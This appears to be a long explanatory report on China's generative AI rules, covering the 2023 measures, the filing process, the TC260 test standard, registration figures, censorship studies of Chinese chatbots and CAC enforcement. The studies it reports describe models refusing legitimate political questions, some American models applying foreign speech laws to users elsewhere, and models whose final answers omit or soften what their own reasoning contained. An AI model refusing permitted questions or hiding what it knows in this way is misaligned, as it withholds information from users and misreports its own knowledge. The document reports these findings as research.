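On April 11, 2023, the CAC published its draft for comment, which is available in English and Chinese in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text, dated July 10, is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws. The main changes were:

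| Subject | April draft | July measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Research | Covers "research, development, and use" of generative AI products | Exempts those who have not offered a service to the public |
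| Responsibility for outputs | Provider answers for them as their producer | Provider answers as a producer of online content |
| Correcting the model | Within three months, by retraining or similar methods | Promptly, with no fixed deadline, plus a report to the authorities |
| Users who misbehave | Suspend or end their service, even for merely unethical conduct | Warn, restrict or suspend them, for illegal conduct only, and report them |
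| Penalty where no other law sets one | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, no fine |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every generative AI service for the public | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |

The accuracy rules changed most. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data were both diverse and true, which no company could have done. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and web text is diverse partly because it contains so many errors and contradictions. Even a model trained on perfect data would sometimes make things up. Under the final text, a company has to show that it took suitable measures, a standard that Angela Zhang compares to negligence.

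The research exemption may have been a smaller concession than it looks. In DigiChina's translation, the April draft covers both developing generative AI and offering it to the public, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft covered developers only if they served the public. Labs could not safely rely on that narrower reading until the July text removed the doubt. The July text also exempted companies that use generative AI only internally.

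The July measures hardly changed responsibility for outputs. Providers are still responsible for what their chatbots produce, and a company that sells access to its model through a programming interface still counts as a provider. Companies did get more room in how they correct mistakes. The April draft could have required them to retrain a model after every new kind of violation, which can be very expensive for a large model. The July measures list retraining as one way to correct a model and set no deadline. However, they also require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the April draft did not.

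The CAC's removal of the fine mattered little. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) puts the maximum at about $13,920, a trivial sum for Baidu or Alibaba. Officials could still suspend a service or impose the larger fines in the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. The CAC also deleted an article requiring providers to collect users' real identities, but the Cybersecurity Law, which the article cited, stayed in force.

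The political restrictions survived almost intact. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. In a law article on the measures, Zou and Zhang also regard content safety as a particular concern of the final text. The CAC can now have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules, a power that was not in the April draft.

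### Who pressed for the changes

Chinese scholars held roundtables on the April draft and published articles proposing specific amendments. Companies lobbied more quietly. According to Carnegie, Baidu was especially active. It had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the CAC published the draft, so it had more to lose than companies still developing theirs.

The data rule was an urgent problem for developers. Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain much that China censors. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article from early 2026 republished by The Star, reports that the rule would have set Chinese companies back by months. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing draft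 policies.

The CAC had issued the April draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final measures. Angela Zhang regards the result as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which officials who wanted to develop AI gained more influence than those who wanted strict control. Minutes of such negotiations are not public, so this is an inference from the changes to the draft and the signatures.

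The NDRC, which had signed neither the algorithm rules nor the deep synthesis rules, was the most important newcomer. Its signature gave an agency that would have to answer for weak investment a formal part in regulating AI. This matters more than its place directly after the CAC, which Carnegie treats as a sign of influence. That place may mean little, since the ministries after the CAC are listed in the State Council's usual order for its departments, which puts the NDRC before the other four.

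Its influence has grown since. The NDRC has promoted "consistency evaluations", in which officials assess how a proposed rule would affect the economy, including business sentiment, before issuing it. A similar check in 2020 might have made regulators consider how their simultaneous campaigns against lenders, shopping sites and ride-hailing companies would affect investment.

The July measures also offer the industry more than the April draft did. They call for shared computing power and public training data, and they cite the law on scientific and technological progress, which the draft did not. Article 3 promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Ten agencies had promised internet finance "moderately relaxed" policies in 2015, before the crackdown, so companies had reason to wonder how long the tolerance would last.

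### Did the cost of the crackdown soften the rules?

The timing supports a connection. The CAC and its partners issued the measures three days after financial regulators fined Ant and Tenpay and announced a return to routine supervision. Youth unemployment had just reached a record high. Both decisions are consistent with the government wanting private companies to invest again.

Advisers' remarks at the time suggest a fear of falling behind. A few days after the measures came out, Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar of AI, published a commentary titled "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times in 2026 that China does not want strict rules to reduce companies' incentive to innovate. Neither of them mentioned Ant or Alibaba in these remarks, and no official is known to have cited the crackdown's losses as a reason for softening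 the AI rules. Angela Zhang does make that link, but she says the government's handling of the pandemic and its intervention in the property market had also destroyed confidence.

The April draft fits the theory poorly. By then the economy had been weak for a year and the crackdown's damage was obvious, yet the CAC still proposed rules that no chatbot could have met. If Beijing had learned to be gentler with technology companies, the CAC was not applying that lesson when it wrote the draft. The other agencies, which had economic goals of their own, more likely brought it to the AI rules.

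Another explanation is that the CAC asked for something impossible and had to withdraw it. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, leans toward this view in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, where he stresses how hard it is to enforce close scrutiny of training data. This explains the change to the accuracy rules well, and perhaps the change to the three-month deadline. It doesn't explain why the CAC narrowed the filing duty, treated users more lightly and dropped the fine, since companies could have tolerated the original provisions. The CAC also relaxed the accuracy rules, which mattered less to it, but kept its bans on political content, even though no developer can guarantee that a model will never break them.

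In September 2023, after many complaints from businesses and investors, the CAC proposed to exempt most ordinary transfers of data abroad from its security assessment. Technical impossibility played no part in this change. The agency had now relaxed two unrelated sets of rules within three months. The state of the economy is the most natural explanation, though the two changes do not show how much of the damage officials blamed on their own crackdown.

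Companies had also won concessions when the economy was strong. The first version of China's e-commerce law, published in 2017, contained eight detailed provisions on protecting data. Two years before the crackdown began, legislators dropped most of them after intensive lobbying by technology firms. Some softening of the AI rules was therefore likely even without the slump, which probably increased it.

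In December 2025, when China's AI companies were again close to the best in the world, the CAC published draft rules on AI companions that once more required developers to use training data reflecting core socialist values. Ding predicted that the CAC would weaken this requirement too. The CAC had probably accepted the 2023 change as a concession to companies and other ministries while keeping its original aim, since it would be unlikely to have tried again if it had concluded then that it could not control training data.

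## What a company must do to register a model

Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures, read literally, requires a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model to complete only a security assessment and much the same online form as a news app would fill in. The article does not describe the separate and much harder generative AI filing, which officials worked out as they went along. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

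In summer 2023 some lawyers called the new process "security assessment 2.0", because the CAC seemed to be returning to its 2018 rules for new technology, which also involved the police. Since then the CAC has run the new process alone.

### Which services need which filing

Article 2 of the measures exempts research and internal use. For services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion, the requirements depend on what the service does and whose model it uses.

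A short-video app that picks clips for each viewer needs only a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry. Companies that generate text, images or voices must also enter the registry, as must those that supply them with the technology, according to an April 2026 overview by Han Kun. One model can therefore appear twice. Baidu filed its Ernie model once for a consumer app and once for the technical support it provides to business customers.

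The start-up's chatbot needs the registry entry and then the generative AI filing. So do image generators and models that a company offers through a programming interface (API). The boundary of what counts as "public" is vague. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret the term broadly and sometimes include products meant only for business customers.

If the start-up had instead used an API to build its chatbot on a model that Alibaba had already filed, it could have used the lighter local registration. It would still have had to submit most of the same documents, but the Guangzhou guide exempts such companies from the security assessment report. The local CAC office handles the registration and issues an "online number" instead of a filing number.

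### From the finished model to the launch

The start-up begins with the algorithm registry. It registers itself on the CAC's website, waits for approval, and then enters the algorithm. It uploads a signed pledge, a statement on how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the text for publication.

It then asks the provincial CAC office for the form for the generative AI filing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that companies start this step themselves, while others said that the CAC always asks for it after the registry entry. The Guangzhou guide has the company go to the provincial office. The start-up must put together:

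- the form and the security assessment report
- the user agreement and the privacy policy
- the rules it gave to its annotators, the people who label examples for training
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions
- details of the API, and test accounts for officials

The guide calls for test accounts both with and without the company's added content filter, so officials can see the model's output before the filter removes anything. A company would therefore find it hard to hide that it had put a strict filter on an untrained model.

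The provincial office reads the papers and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, it tells the start-up what to change in either, and the start-up makes the changes and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the papers and does its own technical evaluation. If the model passes, the CAC issues a number. If it fails at this stage, the start-up has to begin the filing again.

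Some provinces may handle registration differently from Guangdong. Some of the lawyers said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only passed on the documents. A few had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies to do the testing, but could not say which agencies.

Applicants get limited guidance on why they failed. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024, according to which ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI all had to go through the review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a CAC team came to the office and did the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear", asked its competitors for advice, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

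The algorithm rules give officials thirty working days to act on a complete filing, but the Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for either level of the generative AI review. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, Sabio warns that the filing can affect where a product is hosted, how its data flows, which Chinese company operates it and when it launches. Sabio's firm helps foreign developers enter China, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but a company that learned of these demands only after building its product would lose time.

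After the launch, the start-up must report changes to the filing, and the rules are least clear about this step. The technical standard for these filings requires a new in-house assessment after an "important" update but does not define the word. The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, though developers update their models all the time. Evidently, either most updates do not count as changes to the filing or companies file new versions as new services. Adding a new type of device does seem to count, since Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

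### The technical standard

A technical standard sets out what the start-up's assessment must cover. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first version in February 2024 as a technical document called TC260-003. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The second version, a national standard called GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on November 1 of that year. CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks this standard as recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, so an applicant has little reason to ignore it.

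Companies helped to write the rules for their own models. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and iFlytek were among the organizations that drafted both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the second. Ant also helped draft both, and the first came out less than a year after financial regulators fined the company.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and three banks of test questions. It uses the first bank to check whether the model's answers contain any of the risks. The second holds questions that the model must refuse, and the third holds questions that it must answer. The minimum numbers for each risk show which groups matter most:

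| Group of risks | Risks | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violating core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets | 5 | none | 20 | none |
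| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | none | 20 | none |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | none | 20 | none |
| Minimum size of the whole library or bank | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The minimums per risk add up to only 2,500 keywords, 1,130 general questions and 340 must-refuse questions. The company chooses the rest. It must update the keywords at least once a week and the questions at least once a month, to keep up with the news and changes in censorship. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, concludes from these priorities that political censorship is the standard's bottom line.

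### Cleaning the training data

Before the start-up collects training data from a website or a data supplier, it must check a sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the start-up may not use that source. It must repeat the check on the data it has collected, then filter what remains using keywords, classifiers (models trained to recognize forbidden content) and human reviewers.

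In the final check, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software then checks at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean. The software's pass mark is higher, probably because people notice problems that a keyword search misses.

Under the standard, the start-up must also keep records of where its data came from. It needs licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased ones, and users' permission before it trains on their conversations. It may not collect web pages whose owners have disallowed crawling. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that such rules are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a company can conceal the data it isn't supposed to use. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly called for fewer limits on training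 data and more on models' outputs.

The 2025 standard gave developers some of what they wanted by dropping two rules from the 2024 document. The first barred them from training on information that China blocks online. The second barred them from building services on another company's model unless that model had been filed. This seemed to exclude foreign models such as Meta's Llama, although some lawyers thought a company could still register if it fine-tuned one enough. The 2025 standard also omits an instruction for companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons.

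### How many failures a model may have

The model itself must meet three standards. At least 90 percent of its answers to the general questions must be free of all 31 risks, in both human and automated review. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the must-refuse questions, and it may refuse at most 5 percent of the must-answer questions.

If the start-up uses the smallest samples allowed, it can afford the following failures:

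| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| General questions, judged by people | 1,000 answers | 90% clean | 100 |
| General questions, judged by software | 1,000 answers | 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it must answer | 300 | 5% refused at most | 15 refused |

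The model can give at most 100 bad answers to the general questions and still pass. It has to pass every test, so good results in one do not make up for a bad result in another.

The standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be acceptable before any filtering. The public sees only the answers that get past the filter. If the filter caught nine out of ten bad answers, a model that just passed would show users bad answers to about 1 percent of questions designed to produce them, and ordinary users rarely ask such questions.

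The pass marks also apply to the whole sample, not to each risk. Suppose the start-up's model answers every question about separatism that it should refuse but makes no other mistakes. A bank of 500 must-refuse questions needs only 20 on separatism, and a random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. The limit is 15 mistakes, so the model would usually pass. No official who tried the model would approve it, which shows why the government does not rely on companies' own results.

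Chance also affects the result because the samples are small. A model that refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions on average would fail roughly four tests in ten by answering more than 15 of the 300 questions. At an average of 97 percent, it would fail about one test in fifty. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with these filings, recommends aiming for 97 percent. It also recommends using 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, because provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires.

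Companies run these tests themselves and write the questions, which gives them an obvious opportunity to make the tests easy. They may hire an outside agency, but according to people in the industry, hardly any had done so by 2024. The standard's question-and-answer tests do not require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer, as a determined user might. However, the company must give its questions to the CAC, and officials then test the model with their own questions.

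Of these numbers, only the limits of 90 percent for answers and 5 percent for data sources are requirements in the main text. The other pass marks are in an appendix of reference methods. The 2024 document had them in the main text too, but it let a company report that it had missed a requirement if it explained the reason and how it would fix the problem.

### Why the model may not refuse too much

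The easiest way for a developer to protect itself is to have its chatbot refuse any question that might cause trouble. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the must-refuse questions and very well on the general ones, because a refusal contains no subversion or separatism. The test includes must-answer questions to detect such a model.

The questions must also come close to the forbidden subjects. The question bank must have at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A simple keyword filter therefore doesn't work. If the start-up blocked every question that mentioned Xinjiang, a sensitive topic because of the treatment of Uyghurs there, its chatbot would also refuse to name the region's capital and would soon use up its 15 refusals.

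The standard gives no reason for limiting refusals, but two seem likely. China wants useful AI products, and a chatbot is less useful if it often refuses to answer. The choice of topics also suggests that officials want people to hear the approved account of China's history and politics, which would make the limit a form of content control. Users who are refused an answer may look for one elsewhere.

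To pass, a model can refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions in the must-answer bank, but it must refuse nearly all of those in the other bank. The Financial Times mistakenly described the 5 percent limit as covering all the questions in the tests.

### How many services have registered

The CAC publishes generative AI filings separately from the algorithm registry. The Carnegie Endowment gives 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports 446 more in 2025, for a total of 748. The latest official count is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

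| Period | New generative AI filings | Total filings | New local registrations | Total local registrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | – | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

Filings have accelerated during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 for January and February, and a later entry in the same database records 72 for March and April. The totals imply 120 for May and June. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 for July and August. There were 133 in September and October.

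Local registrations have grown even faster, with 224 in those last two months. More new products now use another company's filed model than their own company's. Over a quarter of the filings come from Beijing, which had 319 by September 24, according to Beijing Daily's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

In August 2024 the algorithm registry held 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms and 446 others, mostly for recommending or ranking content, while only 188 services had completed the generative AI filing. Confusing the two lists therefore inflates the number of services that completed the harder process more than tenfold. Even specialists confuse them. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, reports 2,579 registered "deep synthesis algorithms and generative AIs", but that total combines both lists and 26 local entries, so it also includes the recommendation algorithms.

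The CAC does not publish failures, so nobody outside it can calculate a pass rate. In May 2024 the technology news site 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had filed successfully. The rest had not necessarily been turned down, since research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

### Why this filing worked and the lenders' filing stalled

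Officials treated the filings for both online lenders and chatbots as licences. Very few lenders had passed nearly two years after the 2016 rules came out, but the CAC completed 302 generative AI filings within seventeen months.

Officials who signed a lender's approval took a greater personal risk if the platform collapsed than officials who review a chatbot do. The important signatures for a chatbot come from the company, whose legal representative and managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the assessment under the 2024 technical document. A provincial official who recommends a bad model also shares the responsibility with the national CAC, which does its own review and issues the number.

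The disclaimer in the lenders' rules evidently did little to reassure local financial offices. They were probably more concerned about what could happen to them if they approved a lender. A developer can block a chatbot's forbidden answer the same day, and the CAC can suspend the service if it doesn't, but no official could recover savers' money so easily.

Inspectors could check many things about a lender, but they could not determine whether its borrowers would repay next year, which decided whether the platform survived. Testers can ask a chatbot a thousand questions in an afternoon. The CAC's own test is less predictable than the published one, as the company in Hangzhou discovered, but a developer can adjust its model and try again without closing its business.

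Meeting the requirements could put a lending platform out of business, because its lenders might leave. An AI company, by contrast, loses few customers in China by making its chatbot refuse to discuss separatism, because its legal competitors have to do the same.

The timing of applications also made the CAC's job easier. The lending platforms already held people's savings when they applied, and they all faced the same few deadlines. Companies apply to register most chatbots one at a time, before opening them to the public, so a delay mainly hurts the company that is waiting. The CAC has had trouble with its workload too. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it could not keep up and was thinking of limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. The local registrations have probably reduced some of that workload.

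Finally, the government wanted chatbots, but it no longer wanted online lenders. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its costs for companies. When the lenders' regulators faced a backlog of their own, they ended up closing the industry.

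## Censored answers, penalties and withdrawn features, 2023 to 2026

A company whose chatbot has passed the CAC's tests still has to keep forbidden material out of its answers. Anyone with an account or a copy of the model can check how it does this by asking about Tiananmen Square, for example. The CAC's penalties are harder to study because the agency chooses which cases to publish.

### How often Chinese models refuse

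In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), one of the most careful comparisons so far, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The five American models were two based on Meta's Llama 2 and three from OpenAI's GPT series. The questions covered events that China had censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu asked most models each question 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English.

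In Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

The accuracy results were less clear-cut. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models, but two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

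An error like that could come from gaps in the training data, since China has censored its internet for decades and Chinese web pages may contain little about Liu. If this were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. They also looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive topics that Chinese websites discuss openly. On these, the gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed, whereas it should have remained if the Chinese models were simply less capable.

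Government rules remain the most likely main cause after these checks, although Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved it. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 generative AI measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released later. But its academic origins may also have made its developers less cautious.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), with results from July 2026, tested whether 19 models would help spread political claims. Four of the models were Chinese, and three of those are now very old. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests but only 18 percent of those critical of China, the largest gap of any model. Ten of the 19 models had gaps of less than 10 percentage points. Many of the claims critical of China appear in mainstream Western reporting, so concern about falsehood can't explain the refusals.

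American models are an imperfect baseline because they also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments. According to Fortune (2026), American models sometimes acted as though the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere, even though the researchers ran the tests from Australia. The board warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that applications built on such models could unintentionally spread these restrictions.

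### Trained-in refusals and added filters

A company can control a chatbot's answers by training the model or by adding a filter. Training the model to refuse or to give the official line changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who downloads the weights gets this behavior too. A filter is a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. It runs on the company's own servers, so a downloaded model comes without it.

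Most companies have reason to use both training and filters. Training is unreliable because the same model can refuse a question one day and answer it the next, and a clever user can often get it to answer anyway. A filter is more predictable but has to work fast, because chatbots show their answers as they generate them.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters of five popular services in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship, and asked every service each question five times in English, five in simplified Chinese and five in traditional Chinese. A program typed in the questions as a person would, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. This let them see text that the company had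 sent but the browser had hidden.

When asked who leads China, for example, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service then replaced the answer with an error message about inappropriate content.

The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | All (of 240) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
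| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

Some filters blocked questions before they reached the model. Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao always blocked questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for June 4, the date of the massacre. Other filters blocked the response after the service had searched the web, or while the model was writing. Blocks on the model's answers were inconsistent. Of the 349 questions that triggered one, only 29 did so in all five attempts, presumably because the model worded its answer differently each time.

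Ablove and colleagues point out that Chinese companies have filtered keywords in chat apps and search engines for years and now apply the same technique to AI. At least in this part of the AI regime, the companies' methods clearly came from online media control.

The study counted only visible interventions by a filter, so Doubao's low total does not show that its answers are less restricted than the others'. ByteDance may have trained the model itself to avoid answers that would trigger the filter. The study also included no foreign services for comparison.

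Researchers have to study a model without its filter to find out what censorship is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) found strong censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1. Given the same 10,030 prompts, QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. Alibaba's hosted service, running a different model, blocked a quarter of Ablove and colleagues' questions that same spring. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Alibaba relied mainly on its filter, while DeepSeek had also trained its model to refuse.

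A model that rarely refuses may still give slanted answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the status of Taiwan in Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek's R1 scored zero out of ten in both languages. R1's reasoning, which it writes before its answer, included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". This is strong evidence that the slant comes from training, since a filter can only block text. However, the test was very small, and its scores depend on what its designers accept as a correct answer to a disputed question.

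*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek about 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. But it compared the model's reasoning with its final answers and found that the answers often left out or softened what the reasoning contained. The model evidently had the information, so gaps in the training data can't explain these omissions.

DeepSeek's refusal rate varies from 2 percent in this study to about 36 percent in Pan and Xu's. Much of the difference arises because Pan and Xu also counted polite apologies as refusals. The choice of questions also matters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked about a broad range of social issues and found that DeepSeek refused under 3 percent of the time, mostly on sensitive Chinese topics.

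Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, where a refusal can come from the model's training or a filter, so they can't tell which caused it. When they tested the consumer apps by hand, they also found stronger measures. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes ended a conversation and deleted it from the user's history.

### Is a private chat less dangerous than a post?

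The Party arguably has less to fear from chatbots than from social media. A post can reach millions of people in an evening and show them that others share their anger, while a chatbot's answer reaches one person, who can't use it to find allies or organize a protest. *Information Suppression* cites earlier research that found Chinese censors concentrate on discussion that might lead to collective action. DeepSeek's answers partly fit this pattern, because its reasoning and final answer differed most often when a prompt mentioned the government or called on people to act.

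But the filters also block many questions that are very unlikely to start a protest. DeepSeek's service regularly blocked its own answers about who leads China. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

Another weakness in the argument is that chatbots are less private than assumed. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, so a recurring pattern in its answers affects more people than almost any post. Users can also make a private chat public by posting a screenshot of an embarrassing answer.

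Pan and Xu add that the effect depends on who is asking. People who already know about 1989 mostly ask to test the chatbot. Those who want basic facts lose more, and may not notice, because a chatbot that withholds information still gives a reply. A government that wants to shape what people believe would care about these users even if they never meet each other. The argument may help explain why China allows chatbots to discuss politics at all, but it explains little about which questions they refuse to answer.

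### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC enforces its AI rules mainly through months-long campaigns. In April 2025 it started one against the misuse of AI, such as face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabeled content. By June 20 the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items and closed 3,700 accounts, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

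The campaign also reached some model developers. In a CAC report that Pan and Xu quote, officials said Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. They also said the security company 360 had improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

The CAC announced that its 2026 campaign would explicitly cover large models, checking whether they had registered, how companies reviewed their safety, and how secure their training data were, according to gov.cn. The campaign also targeted "digital swill", the CAC's term for muddled, low-grade AI content. By early September officials had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC said Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao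 had tightened their review of training data and answers. Phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi had started rechecking apps already in their stores.

The CAC was describing the success of its own campaign, and it published no before-and-after measurements of the models. Most of its totals also count posts and accounts, so they are better evidence about people who misuse AI than about the companies that develop it.

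### Labels on AI content

Since September 1, 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Inside Privacy (2025) explains that the CAC issued the rules in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, to implement the labeling duties in its earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The rules require an explicit label that people can see and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the company providing the service. The visible label must stay on the content when a user exports it.

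The labeling rule is one of the simplest AI rules to enforce because a missing label is easy to prove. The CAC announced its first known penalties within three months. In November 2025 it warned apps, ordered them to correct their labeling, and removed some from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). By early May, more than 98,000 accounts had been removed for unlabeled content, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

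### Do leading labs get punished?

Small companies can lose their whole service. In July 2023, a month before the generative AI measures took effect, officials reportedly ordered two little-known sites, including Lingxiang Zhiwen AI, to shut down for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) analyzes two similar cases that the CAC published on September 15, 2026. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that chatted and made images. The company had not added labels of either kind or done a security assessment, and the regulator took the mini-program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to other companies' models. It had also skipped the assessment, but it received only a warning and an order to correct this. HexCode concludes that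 a company can't leave compliance to the developer of the model it uses.

Published cases have also involved leading companies. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity center named the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot among 35 apps that collected personal data illegally, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The most prominent case came on April 28, 2026, when the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products over labeling: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Officials summoned the company, ordered it to fix the problems, issued a warning and penalized those responsible, but gave no details of the penalty, Reuters reported.

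The notice cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the AI rules, according to TechNode (2026). That law provides for fines that the 2023 generative AI measures lack. An amended version took effect on January 1, 2026, and raised the maximum fine for a service that fails to stop prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in cases with especially serious consequences. The CAC did not say whether it had imposed any of the higher fines on ByteDance.

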